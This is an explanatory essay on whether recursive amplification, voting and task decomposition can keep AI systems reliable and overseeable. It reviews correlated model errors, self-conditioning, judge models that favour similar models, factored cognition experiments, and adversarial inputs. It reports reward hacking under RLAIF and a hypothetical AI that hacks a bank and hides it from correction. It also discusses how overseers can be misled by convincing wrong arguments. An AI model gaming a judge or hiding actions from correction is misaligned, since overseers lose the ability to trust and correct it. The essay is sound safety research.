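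If failures were random, even a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would solve nearly every problem at least once in 32 attempts. The models must therefore have differed in how often their failures recurred on the same problems. Developers could estimate c for a particular task the same way, by asking each test question many times and looking for wrong answers that repeatedly get the most votes.

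### When every copy reads the same mistakes

In the Hanoi system, each call received only the current position. Many AI agents also receive a record of their earlier work, and mistakes in that record can affect what they do next.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model got a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models tested performed the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

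The models' accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen proportion of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record was fully correct, which they attributed to the record's length. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, an effect they called self-conditioning. They suggested that models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and that the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

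Larger models were more accurate with long records, but they were no better at handling flawed ones. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but their accuracy still dropped when it contained mistakes.

Self-conditioning weakens voting if all the copies that vote read the same record. Suppose the record is sound in nine cases out of ten, and each copy then fails 0.5% of the time. In the tenth, the record contains an error, and each copy fails 10% of the time. The average failure rate is 1.45%. If failures were independent, a majority vote of three copies would reduce this to about 0.06%. Because the copies become unreliable together, the vote reduces it only to about 0.29%.

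Self-conditioning has at least two remedies. It weakened when the researchers removed earlier turns from the context, which supports using a fresh context for each call. It disappeared in the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This is possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. Telling a model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

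Reasoning models avoided the effect in this experiment, so it is not inevitable in language models. But keeping a running total is a simple task, and a model that ignores its earlier answers may do badly when it needs them. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, including shopping on a simulated website.

Voting on the final answer to a long addition problem helped much less than voting on each Hanoi move. When the team asked models to add many numbers in a single turn, preliminary results suggested that a majority vote only marginally increased how many numbers they could handle. If wrong totals were scattered, the right total should often win even with a minority of the votes. The small gain may mean that samples made the same mistakes, or that the right total became too rare to win.

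### What time horizons can reveal

The simplest model of a long task assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake at every step and can't recover from one. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of H steps succeeds with probability pᴴ. The longest task that the agent completes with probability s is then

Hₛ = ln s / ln p.

The running-total experiment contradicts this model. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, an agent would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on its first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 steps. The Hanoi experiments fit the model better. Their error rate per step stayed roughly stable as the number of disks grew, probably because every call started with a fresh context.

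The model also makes a prediction about the time horizons that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures on software tasks. A 50% horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that an agent completes half the time. An 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of human work, the ratio between them is

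ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32,

whatever the agent's failure rate. For instance, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours should have an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes.

If the 80% horizon were 60 minutes instead, one explanation would be that the tasks differ in difficulty. Imagine an agent that makes a fatal mistake once every ten hours on half its tasks and once every hour on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each kind of task, but its 80% horizon is 26 minutes and its 50% horizon is 108 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. The harder tasks cause most of the early failures, and the easier ones keep the success rate from falling as quickly later.

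Self-conditioning moves the ratio in the opposite direction because it makes failures more frequent as a task goes on. If the failure rate rises in proportion to the time already spent, the ratio is about 0.57. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could offset this effect, so even a measured ratio of exactly 0.32 wouldn't prove that errors are independent.

Other details affect the ratio. An hour of human work may require many model steps in one task and few in another. Agents can sometimes notice and repair mistakes, but in the constant-failure model every mistake is final. If researchers read both horizons off a fitted curve, the ratio depends on the shape of curve they chose. A mismatch would therefore be evidence against the constant-failure model, but it would not show that copies of an agent fail together. To test that, researchers need to run several copies on the same tasks and compare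 which tasks each copy fails.

### Different models that make similar mistakes

If copies of one model share too many errors, developers can ask several different models instead. This helps only to the extent that those models have different weaknesses.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models using three sets of answers. Two came from public multiple-choice leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

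On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture, but other models shared errors too. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

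More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers. Based on the regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, that would rise to about 74%. The questions themselves may explain part of this, because those that even the best models miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

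The 60% figure can't serve as c in the calculation for a tree, because it leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. It still matters for voting. If five models fail on a question but choose different answers, a sixth may be enough to tip the vote towards the right one, whereas it has no effect if the five all choose the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. An earlier and simpler version of the measure is

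(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they should agree on 82% of questions, 81% because both are right and 1% because both are wrong. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.5. In that case both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, so when one model fails, the other has a 55% chance of failing too, instead of 10%. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by taking account of how confident each model was.

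They then studied how similarity between models affects oversight. Models answered 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and nine other models, acting as judges, marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since a model that resembles a capable judge is often capable too. After they adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

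In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers of two models and rated the weaker model higher. It marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers as the standard for marking other models. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underestimated stronger models, since it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was mistaken.

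These results are a problem for any recursion in which models check one another, because a model reviewing an answer is more likely to miss an error if a similar model made it. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, adding models from other companies will provide less protection at the levels where people most need it. However, their results come from test questions with known answers, and deliberately training models differently might make their mistakes more varied.

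### Retrying until a check passes

A system can also reduce its failure rate by checking each intermediate result, retrying until one passes, and then building on that one. Liu and colleagues worked out how reliable this is over a chain of N steps.

Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, let R be the number of attempts allowed at each step, and let α be the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong. The chance that the whole chain is correct is at least

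((1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α))ᴺ.

The first factor covers the risk that every attempt at a step fails the check. Allowing more attempts quickly reduces this risk. In one of the paper's examples, the check rejects half of all attempts, one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, and the chain has 100 steps. With up to 12 attempts per step, the bound on the probability of success is just over 95.6%.

More attempts don't change α, because each new attempt faces the same check. For the system to have a 95% chance of success over a million steps, no more than about one accepted result in 20 million can be wrong, however many attempts it makes.

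Adding a second check reduces α only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Suppose a model's attempts are right 90% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then α, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is about 1.2%, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 29% of the time. Requiring approval from a second, independent checker of the same quality lowers α to about 0.14%, and the chain succeeds 87% of the time. If the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first, the chain still succeeds 29% of the time. Similarity between models therefore affects checking as well as voting.

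Liu and colleagues' bound describes the worst case, in which an accepted mistake ruins everything that follows. A system that can repair earlier results may do better. Their experiments with reused results don't show how often an accepted mistake ruins later work, because the paired mathematics problems were unrelated and an error in the first answer gave no logical reason for an error in the second.

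Four DeepSeek models in those experiments solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt omitted the first problem's solution, 57.2% when it included the answer, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. The second problem didn't depend on the first, so the difference can't come from useful intermediate results. The prompts also contained different instructions, which may explain some or all of the difference.

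### Accuracy in deeper recursions

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained models to call themselves recursively, without any voting. A model pauses in the middle of a problem, passes a smaller problem to a new call and continues when the answer comes back. The new call works in a separate context and returns only its answer. It can also make further calls, so the recursion can reach many levels.

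Many other systems stop after one level of recursion. Yang and colleagues say these include the one in *Recursive Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab on breaking up long inputs. Yang and colleagues proved that a fixed number of levels gives a model no more computational power than summarising its work as it goes along, while unlimited depth can give it much more. The proof assumes that the model follows the procedure correctly, so it puts no limit on the mistakes a model might make in practice.

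The approach was tested on logic puzzles that ask whether any combination of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. The model sets one value and passes the simplified puzzle to a new call. If that call finds no solution, the model tries the opposite value. A fine-tuned model with three billion parameters was right on 98% of puzzles with 4 to 19 conditions and 95% of those with 20 to 30. Its accuracy fell to 64% on puzzles with 31 to 50 conditions, where guessing would give 50%. Several much larger models without this training did little or no better than chance on the hardest group.

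In this search, when a call wrongly reports a solution, its parent accepts the report and passes it up, so the error can reach the top-level call. Wrongly reporting that there is no solution is less dangerous, because the parent keeps looking and may find another. A system could catch false solutions with little computation by requiring each call to return the values it found and testing them against the original conditions.

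In a second experiment, a small model learned to reproduce a solver's search through Go positions on a four-by-four board. On positions like those in its training, the recursive model reproduced 91.8% of the searches exactly, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one context. When Yang and colleagues trained the models on shorter searches and tested them on longer ones, the recursive model scored 38.5% and the other model scored 1%.

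Recursion thus slowed the loss of accuracy but didn't prevent it. These tests also don't isolate the effect of depth, because the longer searches and larger puzzles were unlike the training examples in other ways. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that wrong answers may accumulate as recursion gets deeper. They noted that separate contexts offer some protection, because a call's faulty reasoning never reaches its parent or the other calls. This should limit self-conditioning, but a wrong answer still passes to the parent, and the basic model has no voting step to stop it.

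In a preliminary experiment, the Hanoi team added voting to a recursion of this kind. Agents repeatedly split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on how to split each problem, on the answers to the smallest pieces and on how to combine them. With the depth limit fixed at five, accuracy rose with the number of votes. The system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and reached 95% with six-digit numbers. However, multiplication problems are easy to split, and the agents only had to recognise a good split when one of them proposed it.

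## Which tasks can be divided without losing what matters

Multiplication is easy to split up because each piece means the same thing on its own as it does in the whole problem. Anyone can work out 40 × 7 without knowing what the answer is for. Recursive amplification relies on harder tasks having pieces like this. If they don't, the final answer may be bad even if every worker at the bottom of the tree answers their own question well.

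### When errors stay small

Errors tend to stay small as answers pass up a tree if the task has four properties. Someone can check each part separately, the final answer doesn't depend much on any one part, and workers can do their parts while knowing little about the rest. The fourth property is that something outside the tree, such as an experiment or a program that either runs or crashes, can reveal mistakes that everyone inside has missed. Few tasks have all four, but strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

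A mathematical proof is sound only if every step is correct. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the proof has a 37% chance of being sound. But people can check a step easily, because whether it follows depends only on the statements it cites. If checkers catch 99% of the wrong steps and workers then correct them, the chance of a sound proof rises to 99%.

An average of many estimates is harder to check, but it needs less checking because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose ten people estimate a quantity, and each is typically off by 10 units. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 3.2 units, and an average of ten such averages is off by about 1. The factor λ, by which error grows or shrinks from one level to the next, is then about 0.32. But if everyone relies on the same outdated census and is 10 units too high, the average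 is also 10 units too high, and λ is 1.

Errors matter more when the task is to choose the best of many options. In an online discussion of HCH, the idealised tree of people who consult copies of themselves, one participant imagined using many clones to choose where to buy a house. Each clone studies one aspect of one neighbourhood, such as safety or price. Other clones combine these reports into a judgement of each neighbourhood, and a series of pairwise comparisons determines the winner.

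The work is easy to divide, but comparing the scores favours neighbourhoods that the clones have overrated. Suppose there are 1,000 neighbourhoods, and that their true quality and the clones' independent errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner will score about 46 points above average, but only about 23 of those points will be real. The winner is still a good choice, since the best neighbourhood is about 32 points above average. But anyone who relies on the winning score will overestimate that neighbourhood's quality by about 23 points, more than twice the typical error in a single score.

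The parts of a task can also interact. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* divides the defence of a computer network into three parts, which consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. The third part is necessary because weaknesses that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Two parts form one pair, but 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A worker who sees only one part can't tell which of these combinations deserve attention.

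Judging a novel or a person's character is harder to divide among workers than checking a proof or computing an average. A man who visits his rich aunt every Sunday may seem devoted to her until a letter shows that he is waiting for his inheritance. Workers may have described every visit accurately, but the letter changes what all the visits mean. Without the letter, checking each description wouldn't reveal the mistake, and combining more of them would strengthen the wrong impression.

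### Good parts combined badly

Even if every part is good, someone still has to check how the parts fit together. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. One part of its program asks a person which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that suits everyone, and a third books a table. All three work properly, but the agent could combine them badly by booking a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits everyone.

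Mai and colleagues think people will struggle to divide very complex tasks, so they propose training a planner to do it. A human-level AI solves and judges the parts, the planner combines the solutions, and an automatic checker tests whether the combined solution is correct. The planner's reward depends on the checker's result and the AI's judgements of the parts. The reward does not directly measure whether the complete solution respects people's values.

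The proposal therefore depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that a planner trained on judgements of the parts will also learn to combine them acceptably. They expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent and call for experiments to measure how far it does.

They also point out that dividing a task too finely makes the parts easy to judge but leaves more of the reasoning to how the parts are combined, which the human-level AI can't judge. They recommend parts about as difficult as a human-level judge can handle, and suggest restricting how the planner may combine them. A ban on loops inside other loops would have prevented the extra restaurant bookings, although it would also rule out some useful programs.

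### From binary patterns to film reviews

The toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 had nearly every property that makes a task easy to divide. In one, the agent had to add up a function's values over all strings of six binary digits that matched a pattern such as 0··1·0, where a dot stands for either digit. The algorithm that stood in for the human replaced the first dot with 0, then with 1, and added the two results. Neither half required any information about the other, and the splitting ended when no dots were left.

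The splitting also took far less data to learn than the answers. Christiano and colleagues used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm for each task, while ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. They expected a similar difference on realistic tasks, because dividing a problem with an assistant's help is easier than solving it without one. But they acknowledged that their results gave no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

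They were optimistic about such tasks because organisations often outperform individuals. The division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten agents together do only 10% better than one, the next agent can still learn from them. This is a low bar, but it depends on how we measure "better". A round of training might improve the answers overall while slightly reducing a quality that nobody measures, such as a report's coherence.

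Ought, a research organisation, studied whether people could divide less tidy problems. It used the term factored cognition for solving a problem through many small contributions from people who each see little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes several projects, including relay programming, in which each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for about ten minutes before another took over.

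In the discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalled a puzzle that required a fast test for prime numbers. Someone could write this test in ten minutes without understanding the full problem.

A primality test works well as a separate task because the next programmer needs only one sentence to know what it does. Unfinished reasoning takes longer to hand over. Suppose each programmer has ten minutes, and each turn adds a minute to the time the next person spends reading notes. The first programmer works for ten minutes, the second for nine and the tenth for one, and the eleventh has no time left. The team gets 55 minutes of work in total, however many people help. To get further, someone has to turn the work into a finished piece that others can use without reading how it was made.

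By October 2019, Ought had switched from dividing work to dividing the evaluation of experts' work. More than 60 participants were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments. Ought was also exploring whether language models could do the dividing, and had reached 30% accuracy on a collection of complex questions about information on the web. It reported in *What we do and why* (2019) that it had met its goal of being able to gather substantial evidence on whether factored cognition is feasible.

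An experiment that Ought reported in January 2020 used short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. The method distinguished some valid arguments from invalid ones, because participants could identify implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

Longer arguments make this kind of evaluation harder. Suppose evaluators wrongly reject 10% of sound steps and catch 70% of bad ones, and an invalid argument contains one bad step. With five steps, 59% of valid arguments and 20% of invalid ones pass. With twenty steps, 12% of valid arguments and 4% of invalid ones pass. A valid argument is three times as likely to pass as an invalid one in both cases, but evaluators reject most valid arguments when there are twenty steps. Asking several people about each step would help if they make different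 mistakes.

Adding more evaluators wouldn't help if they all lack the context that shows a step is wrong. An argument might quote a reviewer as calling a film "a triumph" when the full phrase was "a triumph of marketing over talent". Any number of careful evaluators could accept the quotation, even if nobody meant to mislead them. They need either the surrounding text or a reason to ask for it.

### Themes that never reach the summary

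Recursive book summarization was a harder test because the parts of a novel depend on one another. Wu and colleagues tested their system on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book and rated the summaries. These readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a score of 5. They sometimes gave human-written summaries these scores too, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average and, according to Wu and colleagues, often read like lists of events.

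When the model summarised a passage, its input also included, as context, as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. These covered what had already happened, but not what would happen later. Wu and colleagues noted that this is a problem in mystery novels, where a detail from an early chapter may prove important only at the end. By then the summary of that chapter may have left it out.

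Even when a summary keeps a detail, it can lose the detail's connection to the rest of the book. A model trained only to imitate people's summaries summarized Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. In the middle of an account of his political career, the summary mentions that he introduces Laura, who has aggressive breast cancer, but it never explains who she is. Readers rated this the best of that model's nine summaries of the book.

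A person with access to the tree of summaries can trace an isolated fact back to the original text, which Wu and colleagues counted as an advantage of decomposition. This doesn't help with omissions, because the summary contains nothing to trace. Wu and colleagues described a book in which many small details suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can be missing from the final summary even though every chapter summary is reasonable. Voting among several summaries of each chapter wouldn't restore the theme, because leaving the detail out is the right decision for that chapter.

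A different division of the work might recover the theme. Someone who suspects that one sister resents another could ask a worker to count the signs of resentment in every passage. Someone who has finished a mystery could send workers back to look for clues about the murderer. This requires another pass through the book, and someone has to think of the question first. Wu and colleagues used a fixed division, in which every worker received the same request for a summary. They thought that learning how to divide the task might solve some, but not all, of these problems.

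Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much the last stages of summarising lose. They gave a second model summaries of books and film scripts and had it answer questions about the stories. It scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, when given the summaries from one level below the top, and 18.5 when given only the final summary. Some of this difference may reflect length, since the lower-level summaries contain more text. An earlier system that combined a retriever with a reader scored 32.0, but Wu and colleagues had not trained their summariser for answering questions, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the book.

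### Knowledge that works only on whole tasks

A worker can at least go back to the text of a novel. People also have knowledge they can use but not explain, such as how to recognise a face. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* considers an example proposed by Wei Dai. A person who has seen many English phrases with their French translations may learn to translate without knowing how they do it. If they can apply this knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it, they can't break the task into smaller steps.

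Christiano proposed to "go on breaking tasks down anyway". He wanted to keep each input small because a longer one might contain something that manipulates its reader. If the task were to translate a sentence, no translator would see all of it, and he accepted that the translations would get worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the agent might not know French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, which could respond to only the billion most common queries.

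Voting can't restore context lost when a task is divided. The French word "avocat" can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado". Suppose that "lawyer" is right in 80% of sentences, and that every translator who sees only that word chooses "lawyer". A vote among a thousand of these translators will still be wrong 20% of the time. One translator who can read the whole sentence may do better.

Dai argued that the same problem affects the skills people use to divide tasks. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and Christiano awarded half of it to Dai for this criticism and the surrounding discussion.

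To divide a request well, a person has to understand what the user means, know how to do the job, and want to help in a way that keeps the user in control. Each of these may depend on tacit knowledge. For instance, people judge what a request means partly from their general sense of what other people are like. Dai thinks a worker who has only learned to handle small pieces will interpret requests too literally and often fail to notice when a sentence is ambiguous.

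This loss can occur wherever a worker splits a question into smaller ones, because workers throughout the tree lack the same knowledge. A little of the original intention may then be lost at every level, as in Williamson's model of firms. Showing every worker the original request would help, but that is impossible if the request is too large for one worker to read safely.

The tree might instead get the knowledge it lacks from books or from people outside it. Dai thought this would lead to the same dilemma, because an outsider shown a large piece of the task might be manipulated by it, while one shown a small piece couldn't use their tacit knowledge.

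### Ramanujan's street

Mathematical intuition raises a similar problem. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks whether a tree of people could know everything known by an AI that proved theorems the way Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan was famous for reaching results through sudden insights that other mathematicians couldn't explain.

In one story, Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right, and the puzzle is to find that house and n. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He explained that he knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer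 came to mind.

A tree could solve the original puzzle without this insight. On a street of n houses, the totals on either side of house x are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Each of 451 workers could check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square for one possible value of n. Only n = 288 works, which gives x = 204, and anyone can confirm that the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. But the workers would not discover the continued fraction this way, and the person dividing the work might never think to ask for one.

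Zhu thought that explicit reasoning could verify Ramanujan's work, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of his roughly 3,900 results. He saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind those results. One commenter guessed that the tree would have to work out how the AI's methods operated and then reason in the same way. This seemed possible to the commenter, but it might take far more computation than running the AI, because the AI's methods could be opaque and convoluted.

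Another commenter suggested a weaker rule, under which overseers reject any computation they can't understand within a fixed multiple of its running time. This would keep overseers from trusting reasoning that nobody understands, but it could also rule out the kind of reasoning that produced Ramanujan's results.

### Losing ability without losing alignment

Christiano's main answer to Dai was that a tree can lose abilities and remain aligned. Dai had imagined asking an AI to make him money, and the AI hacking into his bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew that Dai would correct it. He also expected a competent agent to avoid such an obvious mistake. On this view, losing tacit knowledge is less dangerous because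 a corrigible AI can still improve if somebody notices its mistakes.

Christiano hoped that a small core of simple skills would be enough to build the rest. He called an overseer universal if enough copies of it could form arbitrarily smart groups. In that case, a giant table of human answers to simple questions could in principle produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if the system consulted it enough times. If the overseer isn't universal, groups of its copies will eventually get stuck. Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core that people understand explicitly and a 50% chance that it will use a messier one learned from people.

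He acknowledged that many abilities might not survive, including ones as important as negotiating treaties and making laws. Moral progress could then fall behind other kinds of progress. He hoped for an AI that could at least discuss this risk sensibly with people and act with its own limits in mind. He thought Dai's objection was reasonable but not decisive.

Another answer is to use larger pieces. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes a high-bandwidth overseer, who can receive any request in ordinary language, from a low-bandwidth one, who can respond only to inputs from a fixed, finite set. With a high-bandwidth overseer, the main question is whether people can divide tasks competently. For example, can someone solve a math textbook problem in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and who each have only 15 minutes with the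 book? This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's question about Hessian-free optimization.

The two approaches can be combined over time if groups of agents are harder to manipulate than single agents. Early agents would work only with small pieces of text. Later agents, trained on the work of groups, might safely read whole sentences and then whole chapters.

Distillation may also restore some of what division loses. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the trained agent doesn't have to divide a problem as the human did and may learn to treat it as a whole. They thought this was important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient. But the agent still learns from the tree's answers, so distillation can recover efficiency more easily than knowledge missing from those answers. For example, if the tree consistently translates "avocat" as "lawyer"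 in recipes, training will discourage the agent from correctly translating it as "avocado".

Dai thought amplification might be aligned if tasks were split into small enough pieces, and might match the best AI systems if the pieces were larger, but he didn't see how it could do both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match only a particular set of training techniques, mainly forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. If those techniques couldn't train an agent to solve a task, he didn't mind if amplification couldn't either.

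### Learning to search without passing on the trick

Dai then asked about creative insight, where a solution suddenly comes to mind after hours or years of thought. A reinforcement learning system might develop this ability by itself, but people can't explain how they have such insights, so they can't divide the process into steps for an amplification tree.

A commenter suggested that agents could learn to search by starting with small problems. Suppose the task is to find a string of 20 binary digits that passes some test. A tree can try all of the roughly one million possibilities. The next agent trains on the results and learns to find such strings faster, which makes it feasible to search strings of 21 digits, and so on.

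Dai objected that an agent might learn a trick that doesn't help with larger problems. For example, an agent searching strings of binary digits might learn that the first digit nearly always depends on whether a certain number in the question is odd or even. To search strings of 21 digits, the tree fixes the first digit and gives each half of the problem to a copy of the agent. The trick doesn't help with the other 20 digits, so each copy still has to search about a million possibilities.

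The commenter replied that agents could also learn to estimate how likely each partial solution is to lead to a complete one. The tree would then search the more promising half first. Dai pointed out that some useful tricks, such as running a program that produces a list of good guesses, don't have this form. The commenter thought the tree might not need every trick, as long as it kept enough of them to search a little deeper each round, but wasn't sure this would solve the problem entirely.

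### When checking is easier than doing

A tree doesn't need to reproduce an insight if it can recognise a good result. In the street puzzle, checking the answer takes only a few sums. Recursive reward modeling relies on evaluating a result being easier than producing it, and Ought moved toward the same approach when it switched from dividing work to dividing evaluation.

But evaluation has to be divisible too. A mathematician can check a proof step by step, but someone judging whether a summary captures a novel's main theme may have to read the whole novel. The labellers in the book project saw only each summary's direct input, which might already have lost the theme. Two people who had read the whole book could notice such a loss, but Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting training data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example.

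As a compromise, developers could check only a few complete results. If readers of whole books found that summaries regularly missed slow changes in a relationship, developers could add a question about relationships to every level of the tree. This would provide outside feedback with much less work than checking every result, but only for tasks that somebody can still do or judge as a whole.

In his prize announcement, Christiano listed obstacles that might "totally kill" his approach. One was that important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to divide safely. Another was that amplification may not work without a much deeper theory of how effective thinking works. Amplification may also magnify some errors or harmful optimization that nobody can easily control.

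The remaining obstacles concerned the safeguards. Corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn or too fragile to survive amplification. It may be impossible to guarantee that an agent behaves safely in the worst case. And overseers may be unable to tell what an agent is doing even if amplification works well. Christiano offered the prize to learn about fatal problems as early as possible, so that he could change or abandon the plan.

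## What happens when an adversary chooses the errors

Safety in the worst case requires more than a low average failure rate, because rare failures become common when something selects for them. In a majority vote among three agents that each fail 1% of the time, two or more fail together in about 0.03% of cases if their failures are independent. An adversary who chooses when they fail, but keeps each agent's failure rate at 1%, can make each of the three possible pairs fail together in 0.5% of cases. The vote is then wrong 1.5% of the time, about fifty times as often as before and more often than a single agent.

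Any strong search for approval has an effect similar to an adversary's, even if no person or AI is scheming. Suppose an overseer scores plans out of ten. No plan deserves more than nine, but she mistakenly gives full marks to one plan in 100,000. If a system draws ten plans at random and carries out the one she scores highest, it has a 0.01% chance of choosing one of her mistakes. If it draws a million plans, the chance is over 99.99%, even though her judgement is just as good.

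Training can have the same effect as this search. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model to earn high scores from another model that acted as judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The tasks were math problems with known answers, so the researchers could check the judge's scores. Those scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. If each agent in a recursion learns to win the approval of the previous system, every round carries this risk.

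### Making bad inputs harder to find

In October 2016 Christiano described the problem of inputs chosen by an adversary under the name security amplification. The aim is to combine copies of an agent so that it is harder to find inputs that make the combination behave badly. Voting doesn't achieve this, because an input that misleads one copy will mislead the others too.

Christiano thought that the difficulty of finding a bad input was a more meaningful measure of security than the chance that a random input is bad. Suppose an agent fails on one input in a billion, with no pattern to the failures. An attacker needs about a billion attempts to find one. Another agent fails on only one input in a trillion, but all of its bad inputs contain the same phrase. An attacker who guesses the phrase can defeat this agent at once.

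Adversaries can exploit people too, using trickery, threats or confusing software to make a sensible person behave badly. A model that learns to imitate that person or win their approval inherits the same weaknesses. Christiano hoped to remove them over many rounds by making each amplified system harder to attack than its members and then distilling it. This works only if each round multiplies the difficulty of an attack. If an attack on the first agent takes a day and each round doubles that time, an attack takes almost 2,900 years after twenty rounds. If each round only adds a day, it takes three weeks.

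The method can't help if the starting agent fails on many ordinary inputs. It also removes only weaknesses that come from the human, so developers would need other remedies for weaknesses that training introduces.

### An argument that convinces at every level

Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which each agent works on a short message and no agent reads the whole input or follows the whole line of reasoning. A message can contain pointers to other messages or to other agents. For example, it might state that x has the property y, where x and y are pointers. The agent can open a pointer, ask another agent about an unopened one, or write a reply.

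Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. Under meta-execution, separate agents handle the words of a sentence and build up a description of its meaning, so none of them has to read the phrase. To cause a failure, an attacker has to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves while they process the input. The agents don't know which phrase to avoid, but they can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard to force any particular phrase on them. The phrase might still turn up by chance in a long computation, but voting can handle those chance failures.

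Arguments are harder to make safe, because somebody eventually has to judge whether they are sound. Christiano considered an AI that is more intelligent than its overseers and gives them a convincing but wrong argument. In meta-execution, agents judge the steps of the argument separately, for instance by asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Other agents then decide whether these judgements, taken together, justify the argument's overall conclusion. If an agent has misjudged a step, breaking the step down further may reveal the mistake. But the agents who assess the combined judgements may be misled too. A further group could examine a more abstract account of their reasoning, but it could also be misled.

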